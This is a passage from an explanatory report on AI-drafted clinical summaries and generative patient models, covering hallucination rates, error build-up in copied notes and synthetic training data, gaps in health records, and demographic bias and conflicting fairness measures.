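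An invented detail is easiest to catch during drafting, because the source notes are at hand and do not yet contain it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that splits a summary into single claims and compares each with the record, using fixed rules for numbers, negations and dates. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, meaning that about 11% of its positive findings were wrong and it missed about 18% of the cases it should have found.

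In a ten-week trial at Stanford, a system read patients' histories, examinations and progress notes and drafted summaries for doctors to review. Okoone's *Agentic AI tools for hospital course summaries* reports that the system wrote 1,274 daily summaries covering 384 discharges, and that doctors used its output in 57% of cases. The doctors judged that 88% of the unedited summaries posed no risk to patients. According to epocrates (2026), the researchers concluded that hospitals may be able to use such systems in patient care with minimal safety risk. The trial is good evidence for use under supervision, but it again measured harm rather than false statements.

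### What a doctor's signature adds

Review by doctors catches some errors, though perhaps fewer when the draft reads well. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared AI drafts of hospital course summaries with doctors' own in a pilot of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts. Yet the attending physicians who supervise them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the doctors' drafts.

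Becker's Hospital Review describes the concern as automation bias, a tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. Automation bias is plausible, but the share of text edited includes stylistic changes, which the AI drafts may have needed less.

Doctors also differ in what they notice. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) shows three annotators' comments on a timeline that GPT-4o made from a published case. One noticed that the timeline left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was important for the diagnosis. Another objected to how it handled two earlier visits, and the third found that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times. The paper also reports that, across 20 cases, agreement among seven annotators on the type of hallucination was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. One doctor's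 signature is therefore weak evidence that every statement in a note is true.

### Copying forward

Doctors often start a note by copying text from an earlier one, which saves time but also copies any mistakes. A model that summarises a chart can repeat mistakes too, because the chart includes earlier summaries. This suggests that AI-written errors could spread from note to note, but the drafting studies above examined summaries one at a time, so they did not test this.

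A simple calculation shows what the build-up depends on. Suppose each new summary adds m false details, and each false detail in the previous summary has a chance s of surviving into the new one. After many summaries, the latest one will contain on average

m ÷ (1 − s)

false details. If m is 1 and half of the old errors survive each time, the average settles at 2. If 90% survive, it settles at 10. Errors in a patient's file would thus build up to a limit, and would grow forever only if nobody ever removed one. The drafting studies give a rough idea of m, but they do not measure s.

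Comet's developers sometimes counted a disease only if its code appeared at two encounters, but copying also defeats this safeguard. If false codes arose independently at 2% of encounters, two given encounters would both have one only 0.04% of the time. But if the second code comes from text copied from the first encounter, it adds no new evidence, and the figure stays close to 2%.

A second language model may also fail to detect the error. In a Mount Sinai study, several models accepted a dangerous false statement because it appeared in what looked like a valid hospital note, according to HIT Consultant (2026). In an earlier Mount Sinai test, six chatbots were given 300 fictional cases written like clinical notes, with made-up medical terms or facts. The chatbots returned inaccurate information 50% to 82% of the time, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*.

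The researchers in these tests planted the falsehoods on purpose, so the results show that models can pass on a false detail, but not how often they do so in ordinary records. Mahmud Omar, the newer study's first author, suggests in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that hospitals use the study's dataset to measure how often their own systems pass on false details.

### Turning notes into timelines

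Extracting events from clinical notes adds errors, even when people wrote the notes. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries from 2001 to 2012, before doctors had language models. Its system lists every event in a summary and either dates it or marks it as earlier than the admission. From 52 summaries of patients with a mental health diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15,891 dated or labelled events. Reviewers, including two psychiatric clinicians, corrected 629 of them (4%), or about 12 per summary.

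The models found events more reliably than they dated them. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 models, with a newer Gemini model as the judge. These are some of the average scores, out of 5:

| Model | Completeness | Faithfulness to the text | Correct timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.77 | 4.90 | 3.44 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 4.98 | 4.98 | 2.67 |
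| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 3.90 | 4.17 | 2.19 |
| Meditron 3 7B (medical) | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.00 |

A judge from the Gemini family may favour Gemini's output, but this would not explain why every model in the table was weakest on timing.

Drugs that a patient took before admission were especially difficult to judge, as was how precise a date the text supports. Both matter because a generative patient model learns from the order of events. If a drug that someone has taken for years is dated to admission, the treatment appears in the training data after the diagnosis instead of before it. Dating the progression of a cancer from notes poses a similar problem.

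Tests on published case reports found other errors in timelines. In a case of opioid use disorder, the model left out the patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use. In another case, it treated simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports that hallucination rates in this task ranged from 0.25% for OpenAI's o1 to 24.6% for GPT-4o. In a separate audit, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time, not to gaps in knowledge.

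Automated judges are a poor substitute for human reviewers here. When Zhang and colleagues had a model turn the corrected timelines into readable summaries, their automated judge flagged 262 possible errors, and human reviewers confirmed only 39. The judge was still useful for identifying which summaries contained at least one error. This result is another reason to treat the Mount Sinai rate with caution, although that rate comes from a different detector.

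Even a perfect extractor would record a heart attack for the patient in the first example, because the signed note states one. Checking the extracted data against the note would not reveal the error, because the two would match. Software has to look elsewhere in the record to catch the error, for instance for a hospital stay, a blood test for heart damage or a prescription. Their absence would not prove the note wrong, since the patient may have received treatment at another hospital.

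### Does training on medical text help?

The evidence is mixed on whether medical language models make fewer of these mistakes than general ones. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* compared seven general models with four medical ones. The general models gave answers free of hallucinations in a median of 76.6% of cases, and the medical models in 51.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its rate rose from 87.6% to more than 97% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

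The questions came from Med-HALT, a set of seven tests, none of which uses patients' notes. Three test reasoning about medical questions, some of which are nonsense. The other four test recall of published articles, for example by asking for an abstract's web address.

The comparison also mixes the effect of medical training with the effects of model size and age. Three of the medical models (PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlphaCare) were adapted from early Llama models and trained largely on research articles and question-and-answer sets. The models they were compared with included much newer ones built for reasoning. The study therefore shows that these medical models are a poor choice for such questions, but showing that training on clinical text causes hallucinations would require testing the same model before and after that training.

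Other comparisons have the same weakness. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 64% for medical models and 67% for general ones. The prompts came from a dataset designed to test for hallucinations, and AI agents did the scoring. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a 2026 study in which three general models outperformed two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both are finished products that differ from a general chatbot in many ways, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of training data.

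### Training on model-written labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the same models before and after training them on text written by another model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce timelines for 1,000 further discharge summaries, and trained five smaller models on 750 of them without first correcting the errors. They then tested the models on the 52 summaries with corrected timelines.

All five models became better at extracting events after training. Meditron, a medical model, improved the most, while Mistral-24B reached the highest score, rising from 0.28 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the five also became better at dating events, but Gemma4-31B, which had the best dating score before training, fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A teacher's mistakes may do more harm to a model that already does a task well, although a drop of this size could also be chance.

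The gains are probably real, but the test is biased towards showing them. The corrected timelines started as Gemini's output, and reviewers left 96% of the events unchanged. A smaller model that learned Gemini's conventions, such as how finely to divide a sentence into events, would score well for that alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the purpose of the training as teaching the format and the decision rules, not medical knowledge.

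### Training on synthetic patients

Shmatko and colleagues trained a new version of Delphi-2M only on wholly synthetic patient histories generated by the original model, then tested it on real people. Its average AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the original, a gap of three percentage points before rounding. The new model thus lost roughly a tenth of the original's advantage over random guessing.

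A three-point loss in average AUC is modest for a dataset that exposes no real patient's history, but the average can hide a large loss for a few rare diseases. The experiment also stopped after one round, so it did not test how much more, if at all, a second model would lose if trained on the output of the first retrained one.

Rare events are likely to be affected most, because they can disappear by chance. Suppose four people have a certain disease in a dataset of 400,000, about the size of Delphi-2M's training set. Suppose also that each model reproduces the disease rates in its training data exactly and generates 400,000 new people at random, who become the only training data for the next model. The number of cases will vary by chance, and if it ever reaches zero, no later model will generate the disease.

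The chance qₜ that a single original case has no successors left after t rounds follows from

q₀ = 0, qₜ₊₁ = e^(qₜ − 1)

and the chance that all four lines have died out is qₜ⁴:

| Rounds | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 50% |

Over many repetitions, the average number of cases stays at four because the disease becomes too common in some datasets and disappears from others, so a check of average rates could miss the problem. A real model would not follow this pattern exactly, because it gives every disease at least a small probability and learns partly from similar diseases.

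Machine-learning researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. They have produced it in text and image models by training each generation only on the output of the previous one. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not measure what happens to medical records.

Systematic errors can build up faster than random ones. If each model in a series trains on the previous model's output and generates 10% fewer sudden falls in blood pressure than its training data contain, the fifth model will generate only 59% of the real number (0.9⁵). If real records instead make up half of the training data from the second model on, the frequency levels off at about 82% of the real one.

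Hospitals are closer to the second situation because real patients keep producing new test results and admissions. The language models that draft notes also learn mostly from other text, so an error in a hospital's records does not automatically return to the model that made it. However, mixing in real data works only if developers know which data are real. They can set aside a file of synthetic patients, but a signed AI draft looks like any other note unless the record has a label showing the text's source.

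## How do gaps in the records distort generated patient histories?

Health records leave out many illnesses that patients have. The patient may never have gone to a doctor, the doctor may not have ordered the test, or the diagnosis may be in another hospital's records. A generative patient model learns how often a disease appears in the records, which is less often than people get it. If some patients' records have more gaps than others', the generated histories can also show false differences in health or hide real ones.

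### Illness multiplied by recording

Leaving false entries aside, a diagnosis appears in a file only if the patient has the disease and someone records it. For a group of similar patients,

rate in the records = true rate × share of true cases on file

The chance that a well-trained model generates the diagnosis tracks the rate in the records. Take two groups of patients who are equally likely to develop a disease:

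| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidence | 10% | 10% |
| Share of true cases on file | 90% | 60% |
| Incidence in the records | 9% | 6% |
| Forecast of a perfectly fitted model | 9% | 6% |
| Recorded cases ÷ predicted cases | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True cases ÷ predicted cases | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Groups A and B have the same real risk of the disease, but generated patients in Group A get it one and a half times as often as those in Group B. The model still looks perfectly calibrated in both groups when checked against the records.

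Researchers cannot detect this problem from the records alone. A third group with a true incidence of 15% and 60% of its cases on file would also have a recorded incidence of 9%, like Group A. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) formalizes this relation by assigning each group its own probability that a true case has a label. It assumes that this probability is the same for every case in the group, but mild cases are probably easier to miss than severe ones, so generated patients may lack mild disease in particular.

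Statisticians call diagnosis records of this kind positive and unlabelled data. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) treats diagnosed patients as positive examples and everyone else as unlabelled, because a person without a diagnosis may still have the disease. Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) explain why these gaps are hard to notice in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*. A laboratory test without a result is visibly incomplete, but a missing diagnosis code looks the same whether the patient has no diagnosis or another provider made one and did not share it.

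Researchers often treat unlabelled patients as healthy. For example, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) notes that many sepsis models define sepsis by laboratory results, so an untested patient counts as not having it. If two groups are equally ill but doctors test one less often, the model learns a lower risk for that group. Doctors who rely on the model may then test the group even less, which leaves fewer of its cases in the next training dataset.

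Good calibration against a hospital's own records is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy for some outcomes than for others. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) simulated 256 futures of up to seven days from each of 103,579 points in hospital stays in Tokyo. The ratio of observed to expected events was close to 1.0 for all eight outcomes tested. This result is convincing for deaths in hospital and blood transfusions, which staff are almost certain to record, but less convincing for low blood potassium, which is recorded only if a doctor orders the test.

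### How much the records miss

To measure the gaps, researchers compare a hospital network's records with insurance claims, which also cover care elsewhere. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) did this for Americans aged 65 and over with heart disease, diabetes or related conditions. An algorithm picked out the 20% of patients whose records were likely to be most complete. These are the results for heart attacks and strokes within a year, among 103,061 patients of one Massachusetts network:

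| | Less complete records | More complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event in the network's records | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Patients with an event in the records or the claims | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of these patients whom the records identify | 28.1% | 59.9% |

Patients with less complete files look healthier in the records alone, but sicker once the claims are added. A generative model trained only on the records would reproduce the healthier picture. However, a yearly rate of 26.8% seems too high for new heart attacks and strokes, so the claims probably include follow-up visits for old ones. The real gap may therefore be smaller than the one in the table, which makes the reversal less certain.

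Kar and colleagues also trained conventional prediction models and tested them against outcomes from the records alone and from the records combined with claims. For patients with less complete records, the AUC for heart attacks and strokes was 0.750 with the records alone and 0.659 with the claims included. Testing on the same incomplete records therefore made the model look much better than it was. The records contained about 80% of deaths, and the two AUCs for death were nearly identical (0.744 and 0.743).

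Gaps are large in other networks too. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* that one Florida network captured an average of 20% of its patients' encounters, and that a second network, tested with claims from Louisiana, averaged 31%. These figures exclude patients with no captured encounters. Among Florida patients with less than 10% of their encounters captured, the records understated a standard score for chronic illness by 2.24 points, compared with 0.34 points among those with at least 80% captured. The share captured also differed between ethnic groups.

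Chronic diseases suffer less from these gaps than single events do. Lee and colleagues found that the records gave an acceptable picture of 30 chronic conditions and 12 common drugs once they contained about 30% of a patient's encounters. Repetition is a likely reason. If a network captures each visit with probability c, independently of the others, and doctors code the disease at n visits, the chance that it appears at least once is

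1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each visit has a 30% chance of being recorded (c = 30%), a disease coded at five visits, such as diabetes, has an 83% chance of appearing in the records, but a stroke treated in a single hospital stay has only a 30% chance. A model trained on these records would generate diabetes at nearly the right rate but far too few strokes.

Hospital records can lack a diagnosis of even a chronic disease when treatment begins. Using data from hospitals in Taiwan, *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* examined people who took diabetes pills. In the six months before their first recorded prescription, only 3% had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis in the hospital records, compared with 68% in the insurance claims. A model trained on those hospital records would learn that patients usually start diabetes pills without a recent diabetes diagnosis.

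### How one missing event changes later ones

A generative model draws each event on the basis of the events before it, so a missing diagnosis can affect everything that follows. Suppose Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 100 have diabetes and 60 have it on file. Suppose also that 30% of people with diabetes and 5% of the others develop kidney disease, and that the records contain every case of kidney disease. Among the 940 people without diabetes on file, the rate of kidney disease is

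(40 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.05) ÷ 940 = 6.1%

A perfectly fitted model gives all 940 people this risk. The figure is right on average, but it is about a fifth of the real risk for the 40 people whose diabetes is missing from the file.

In this example the distortion does not grow, because doctors find all the kidney disease anyway. It grows if one diagnosis leads to the next. Doctors regularly test the kidneys of patients they know to have diabetes. Take the extreme case, in which they find kidney disease only in patients with diabetes on file, and find anaemia caused by kidney disease only in patients with kidney disease on file. If each step has the same recording rate as in the first table, these are the shares of true cases that reach the records:

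| Diagnosis | Group A | Group B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Kidney disease | 81% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Anaemia from kidney disease | 73% | 22% | 3.4 |

The same thing happens within a simulated future. If the software does not draw diabetes for a patient, its later draws follow the pattern of people without known diabetes, who have fewer kidney tests and fewer recorded kidney problems. If doctors instead found each disease independently, Group B's share would stay at 60%. Real care is presumably somewhere in between.

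In intensive care, a patient's earlier treatment can help predict what happens next. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* matched 404 pairs of patients who were receiving one form of organ support, for the lungs or the circulation. One patient in each pair had just started support, and the other had just come off a second form. Patients who had just started were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be free of support within a day, and the model predicted a difference of 6.4 points. Two simpler models, which used only the current support and its timing, gave both patients in a pair the same forecast. If a record omitted the earlier support, the larger model would also lack that information.

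After recalibration, this model's forecasts from real histories were accurate on average, but its simulated courses still drifted from real ones. Over 14 days, 44.2% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 29.7% of real patients. The average stay was nearly right, at 2.92 days in the simulations and 2.80 in reality. These errors come from the model, since the real and simulated courses are based on the same records. But an error caused by a gap in the records would pass from one simulated event to the next in the same way.

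Measuring this growth is harder than it seems. *Clin-JEPA* (2026), which predicts a numerical summary of a patient's condition, splits the growth of error into two factors:

growth of error = loss of skill × growth in the patient's distance from the starting point

The first factor compares the model with a simple guess that the patient will stay the same. If the error triples while patients move three times as far from where they started, the model has lost no skill. A model whose summary of the patient hardly changes will show little growth in error, even if it predicts nothing useful. Sparse records could also make the growth in error misleadingly small, because little in them changes.

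Training on patient histories seems to slow the accumulation of errors. In *EHRWorld* (2026), models trained this way scored 0.755 to 0.765 on simulations of full trajectories, while medical language models such as MedGemma scored 0.401 to 0.506. These scores measure agreement with the records, so they do not show whether the simulations compensated for events missing from those records.

### What Delphi-2M learned from UK Biobank

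Shmatko and colleagues examined how gaps in UK Biobank affected Delphi-2M, and found several distortions in its output.

Survivor bias arises when a dataset includes only people who lived long enough to join it. UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, so it contains no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly, such as some cancers. Suppose that, in a group of 10,000 people aged 50, 100 develop a disease that kills 80 of them before they turn 60, and another 100 develop a harmless one. If nobody else dies, a study that recruits the survivors at 60 would include 20 people with the deadly disease and 100 with the harmless one. A model trained on this study would generate the deadly disease at about a fifth of its true rate at age 50, and every simulated patient who got it at that age would survive to 60.

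Recruitment creates a second problem because the recorded death rate jumps from zero when participants join, which is also when the study records their weight, smoking and drinking. A model could wrongly attribute the jump to those entries. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the entries to random times between 20 years before recruitment and 40 years after it. They acknowledge that this probably also weakens the model's estimates of the real effects of smoking and the other traits. They consider the model unreliable after age 80 because few participants had been followed past that age.

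Selection bias arises when the people in a dataset differ from those it is meant to represent. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier, wealthier, better educated and more likely to be white than the British population as a whole. Within the cohort, recorded disease rates are lower among white participants and higher among more deprived ones. Delphi-2M reproduces both patterns although neither ethnicity nor deprivation was an input, so it must have learned them from its other inputs, such as earlier diagnoses. This result does not show how much the patterns are due to real differences in illness rather than differences in how illness is recorded.

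The largest measured effect comes from the way UK Biobank combines its sources. Diagnoses come from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source covers every person and period. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates about ten times higher, on average, in people whose histories include other hospital records than in people whose histories don't. For example, hospital data are the source for 93% of cases of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood. The model predicts a septicaemia rate for people with any other hospital record that is eight times the rate for people without one.

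Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But missing sources alone could produce a large effect. Imagine 10,000 people who all have a 2% risk of septicaemia. The study has hospital data for only 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those have an earlier hospital diagnosis:

| | People | Septicaemia on file | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier hospital diagnosis | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% |
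| Without one | 6,000 | 20 | 0.33% |

The recorded rates differ by a factor of six, although everyone has the same risk. A model trained on these data would predict a higher rate of septicaemia after any hospital diagnosis, even a broken wrist, because the diagnosis shows that the study has the person's hospital data. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of Delphi-2M's associations are artefacts of this kind, but they do not estimate what share. They also found that diseases tended to influence the predicted rates of other diseases more when both came from the same data source.

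### What the Danish test can and cannot detect

Shmatko and colleagues tested the unchanged model on Danish registries, which cover the whole population. They gave it the histories of residents aged 50 to 80 up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and compared its predictions with the diagnoses made in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country also tended to be easy to predict in the other (correlation 0.76).

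The drop is small, especially since the British test used later records from many of the people whose earlier records had trained the model. The Danish data also lacked information on weight, smoking and drinking, which may explain some of the drop. Much of what Delphi-2M learned about the order of diseases therefore seems to hold outside a group of British volunteers.

The result is weaker evidence about the disease rates in generated histories, because a model can rank people well by risk even if all its rates are too low. The Danish diagnoses also have gaps, because they come from a register of hospital admissions. If doctors in both countries tend to overlook the same disease in the same kinds of patient, the model will score well for predicting who gets the diagnosis, even if it doesn't predict who has the disease.

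### Blank periods in Comet's histories

Comet's data come from 310 health systems, so they should have fewer gaps than the records of a single network. But Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that care received outside these systems still leaves gaps before, within and after patients' recorded histories. A gap at the start can make an old disease look new, because its first code appears when the patient starts care at a participating hospital.

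To limit the problem, Waxler and colleagues included only adults who had at least two face-to-face encounters within two years. This removes many people who get most of their care elsewhere, but it also removes healthy people who rarely see a doctor. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that sicker patients have much more data. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in a class for severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Comet's rule is much looser than a requirement for many test results, so its effect is probably smaller, but while it counteracts the undercounting of disease, it also skews the data towards sicker patients.

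The remaining gaps enter Comet's output through its time tokens. When a patient's record shows no events for a long time, the software fills the gap with tokens that each stand for six months, and the model learns to generate similar gaps. A simulated patient with no further events before the end date counts as having had no stroke. If one in five of the patients who have a stroke has already left the participating hospitals, those strokes are missing from the records, and a true risk of 10% becomes a forecast of 8%. In their evaluation, Waxler and colleagues did not explicitly account for histories that end early.

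A gap in a patient's record can even hide a death. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the records of people with advanced lung cancer with a more complete source of death dates. Among those whose deaths were missing from the records, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. A model trained on such records could learn that very ill patients often stop having events, and generate a long gap where it should generate a death. In these records, the missing deaths had a small effect on estimated overall survival, and changed the median by about half a month for one common treatment. The effect rose to 3.3 months in a simulation where the records contained only 63% of deaths.

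### When a gap is useful information

A gap can also carry clinical information. Missingness is called informative when it depends on the patient's health, access to care or place of treatment. For example, a family doctor may not measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient seems to be at low risk, and that judgement is often right. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) cites a finding that, for many common laboratory tests, the timing of the doctor's order predicted death within three years better than the result did. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, a model given only which measurements were missing predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.68.

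On this view, removing the traces of doctors' decisions would throw away some of the best evidence in the file. The argument is strong for forecasting, but it depends on doctors continuing to behave as they did when the data were collected. Groenwold tested this with 20,000 artificial patients. Doctors measured a risk factor in about half of them, mostly those at higher risk, and the model used both the value and the fact that it was missing. Groenwold then applied the model to new patients under four measurement policies:

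| Whom doctors measure once the model is in use | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patient as before | 0.699 | −0.4 points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

Under the old policy, the model did better than one trained and tested on complete measurements (0.663), because the decision to measure also reflected something about the patient that was not in the data. When doctors measured everyone, the predicted risks became more than ten percentage points too high on average, because the model had learned to associate a measurement with higher risk.

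Telling a model which values are missing does not always help. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, simulated repeated visits by older people and used them to predict falls. Adding this information made almost no difference to the model's AUC, even when the risk of falling depended on whether values were missing. Each simulated dataset had only 250 patients, so the result may not carry over to models trained on millions.

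*Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods, considers it unproblematic for a model to use measurement patterns if it stays in the setting where researchers developed it. Groenwold is more cautious, because the model itself can change that setting. Once doctors know that a cholesterol test affects the predicted risk, they may order it for different patients. Groenwold suggests that testing habits may change less if the model runs inside the record software and doctors do not see which inputs it uses. Doctors could still change their testing in response to the predictions.

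It also matters whether the gap is in the patient's history or in the outcome being predicted. A missing cholesterol test can be a valid predictor of death if the data include nearly all deaths and doctors keep ordering the test for the same reasons. But it is an error to treat the lack of a recorded stroke as proof that no stroke happened, even if that gap predicts other gaps well.

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the forecast is used. Comet's predictions of how many office visits, emergency visits and admissions a patient will have in a year were well calibrated. A hospital planning its staffing needs to know how many visits it will receive, so its forecast should include the chance that patients go elsewhere. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient will have a stroke needs a forecast that counts the stroke wherever it is treated. Simulated futures that are accurate for the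 hospital can therefore be too optimistic for the doctor, because they may leave out strokes treated elsewhere.

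## Do generated patients reproduce or widen differences between demographic groups?

Models trained on health records seem mostly to reproduce the group differences in those records, although their developers have published few tests by sex or race. General language models that generate patients from a short prompt can widen the differences greatly. In one experiment, men made up at least 93% of the patients with high blood pressure generated by the largest models from three developers, compared with 52% of real patients with the condition.

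### Four sources of a difference

A gap between two groups of generated patients can have four sources, which call for different responses:

| Source | Invented example | What would remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A real difference in disease | Women get more autoimmune disease than men | Nothing should, because the gap is accurate |
| Unequal access or diagnosis | Doctors overlook more heart attacks in women | Better diagnosis and more complete records |
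| Small numbers | The data contain only five patients from a small ethnic group with a certain cancer, and by chance four of them died early | More patients from that group |
| The generator itself | Women are 40% of the real heart patients but 25% of the generated ones | A change to the generator |

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes "disparity", a difference in the quality of care, from "algorithmic bias", a difference in a model's results that may lead to unequal allocation or outcomes.

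Real differences and unequal diagnosis are in the records before training starts. A generator reproduces these differences if it copies them at the same size, and amplifies them if it makes them larger. For a disease rate,

generated ratio = true ratio × recording ratio × generator ratio

where each ratio compares Group B with Group A. For example:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
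| True rate | 8% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Share of cases on file | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Rate in the records | 6% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Rate in generated patients | 6% | 4.8% | 0.8 |

In reality the disease is 50% more common in Group B, but among generated patients it is 20% less common. Comparing the generated patients with the records would reveal only the error the generator added.

The generator ratio varies by chance when a group has few patients in the training data. Suppose 1% of patients have a complication after an operation, and the training data contain 100,000 patients from Group A and 500 from Group B. The standard error of the observed rate is 0.03 percentage points for Group A and 0.44 for Group B, so a model could easily learn a rate of 0.5% or 1.5% for Group B. This error would change with a new sample of patients, whereas a flaw in the generator's design would tend to push the rate in the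 same direction each time.

Demographic groups shrink quickly when researchers combine traits. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and three kinds of insurance make 120 groups, so a dataset of 10,000 patients averages only about 83 per group. *MedEqualizer* (2025) warns that poor representation of such intersectional groups can lead to biased decision-support systems.

### Three definitions of fairness that can conflict

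Demographic parity means that a model selects the same share of each group, for example to receive extra care. Equalised odds means that the model has the same true positive rate (the share it flags of patients who will have the event) and the same false positive rate (the share it flags of those who will not) in every group. Calibration within groups means that predicted risks match observed frequencies in every group, not just across all patients.

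Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and a hospital offers help to those at 60%. Each group has 100 patients:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 60% | 50, of whom 30 have the event | 20, of whom 12 have the event |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 50, of whom 5 have the event | 80, of whom 8 have the event |
| Share selected for help | 50% | 20% |
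| True positive rate | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it has neither demographic parity nor equalised odds. The hospital could reach demographic parity by also selecting 30 patients at random from the 80 low-risk patients in Group B. About three of these would have the event, so only 30% of the selected patients in Group B would have it, compared with 60% in Group A. The model would still not have equalised odds, because the false positive rate would be 44% in Group B and 31% in Group A.

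The conflict follows from an identity. If p is the share of a group that has the event, and v is the share of selected patients who have it, then

false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

When the event rate p differs between two groups and the positive predictive value v is the same, the groups cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, unless every selected patient has the event or the model identifies none of the patients who have it. A better model can reduce this conflict but rarely removes it.

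*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five language models on emergency triage, in which staff rate how urgently each patient needs care, and found that two measures of bias disagreed. Among patients to whom DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same rating, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But when the researchers changed only the patient's sex in a case description, the same model showed the strongest directional bias of the five, with a ratio of 2.15 between the sexes. Both results can be true because the first measure, calibration, compares groups of different people, while the second compares two versions of the same patient.

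The right fairness measure depends on how the model's output will be used. Demographic parity is a poor goal for generated disease histories, since equal rates of breast cancer in men and women would give men far too many cases. Calibration within groups suits a forecast that a doctor will read as a probability, and equalised odds matters more when a prediction determines who gets scarce help. Researchers usually check all of these measures against recorded outcomes. If a model correctly predicts a stroke that nobody records, the prediction counts as a false alarm, which makes the model look worse in groups whose strokes often go unrecorded.

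### How a proxy carries unequal access into a score

The best-known case of bias in health prediction is a conventional algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used predicted cost of care as a proxy for need, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

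Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and has care costs of $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has costs of $7,000. If a programme offers extra help to patients with predicted costs above $9,000, even an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will exclude the patient with worse access to care.

Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, Healthcare Dive reports. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a fairer choice by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation. This would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving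 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the figures describe one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other systems may have larger or smaller gaps, but the mechanism is general. Better forecasting would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting a measure of health instead, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and later developed a corrected version.

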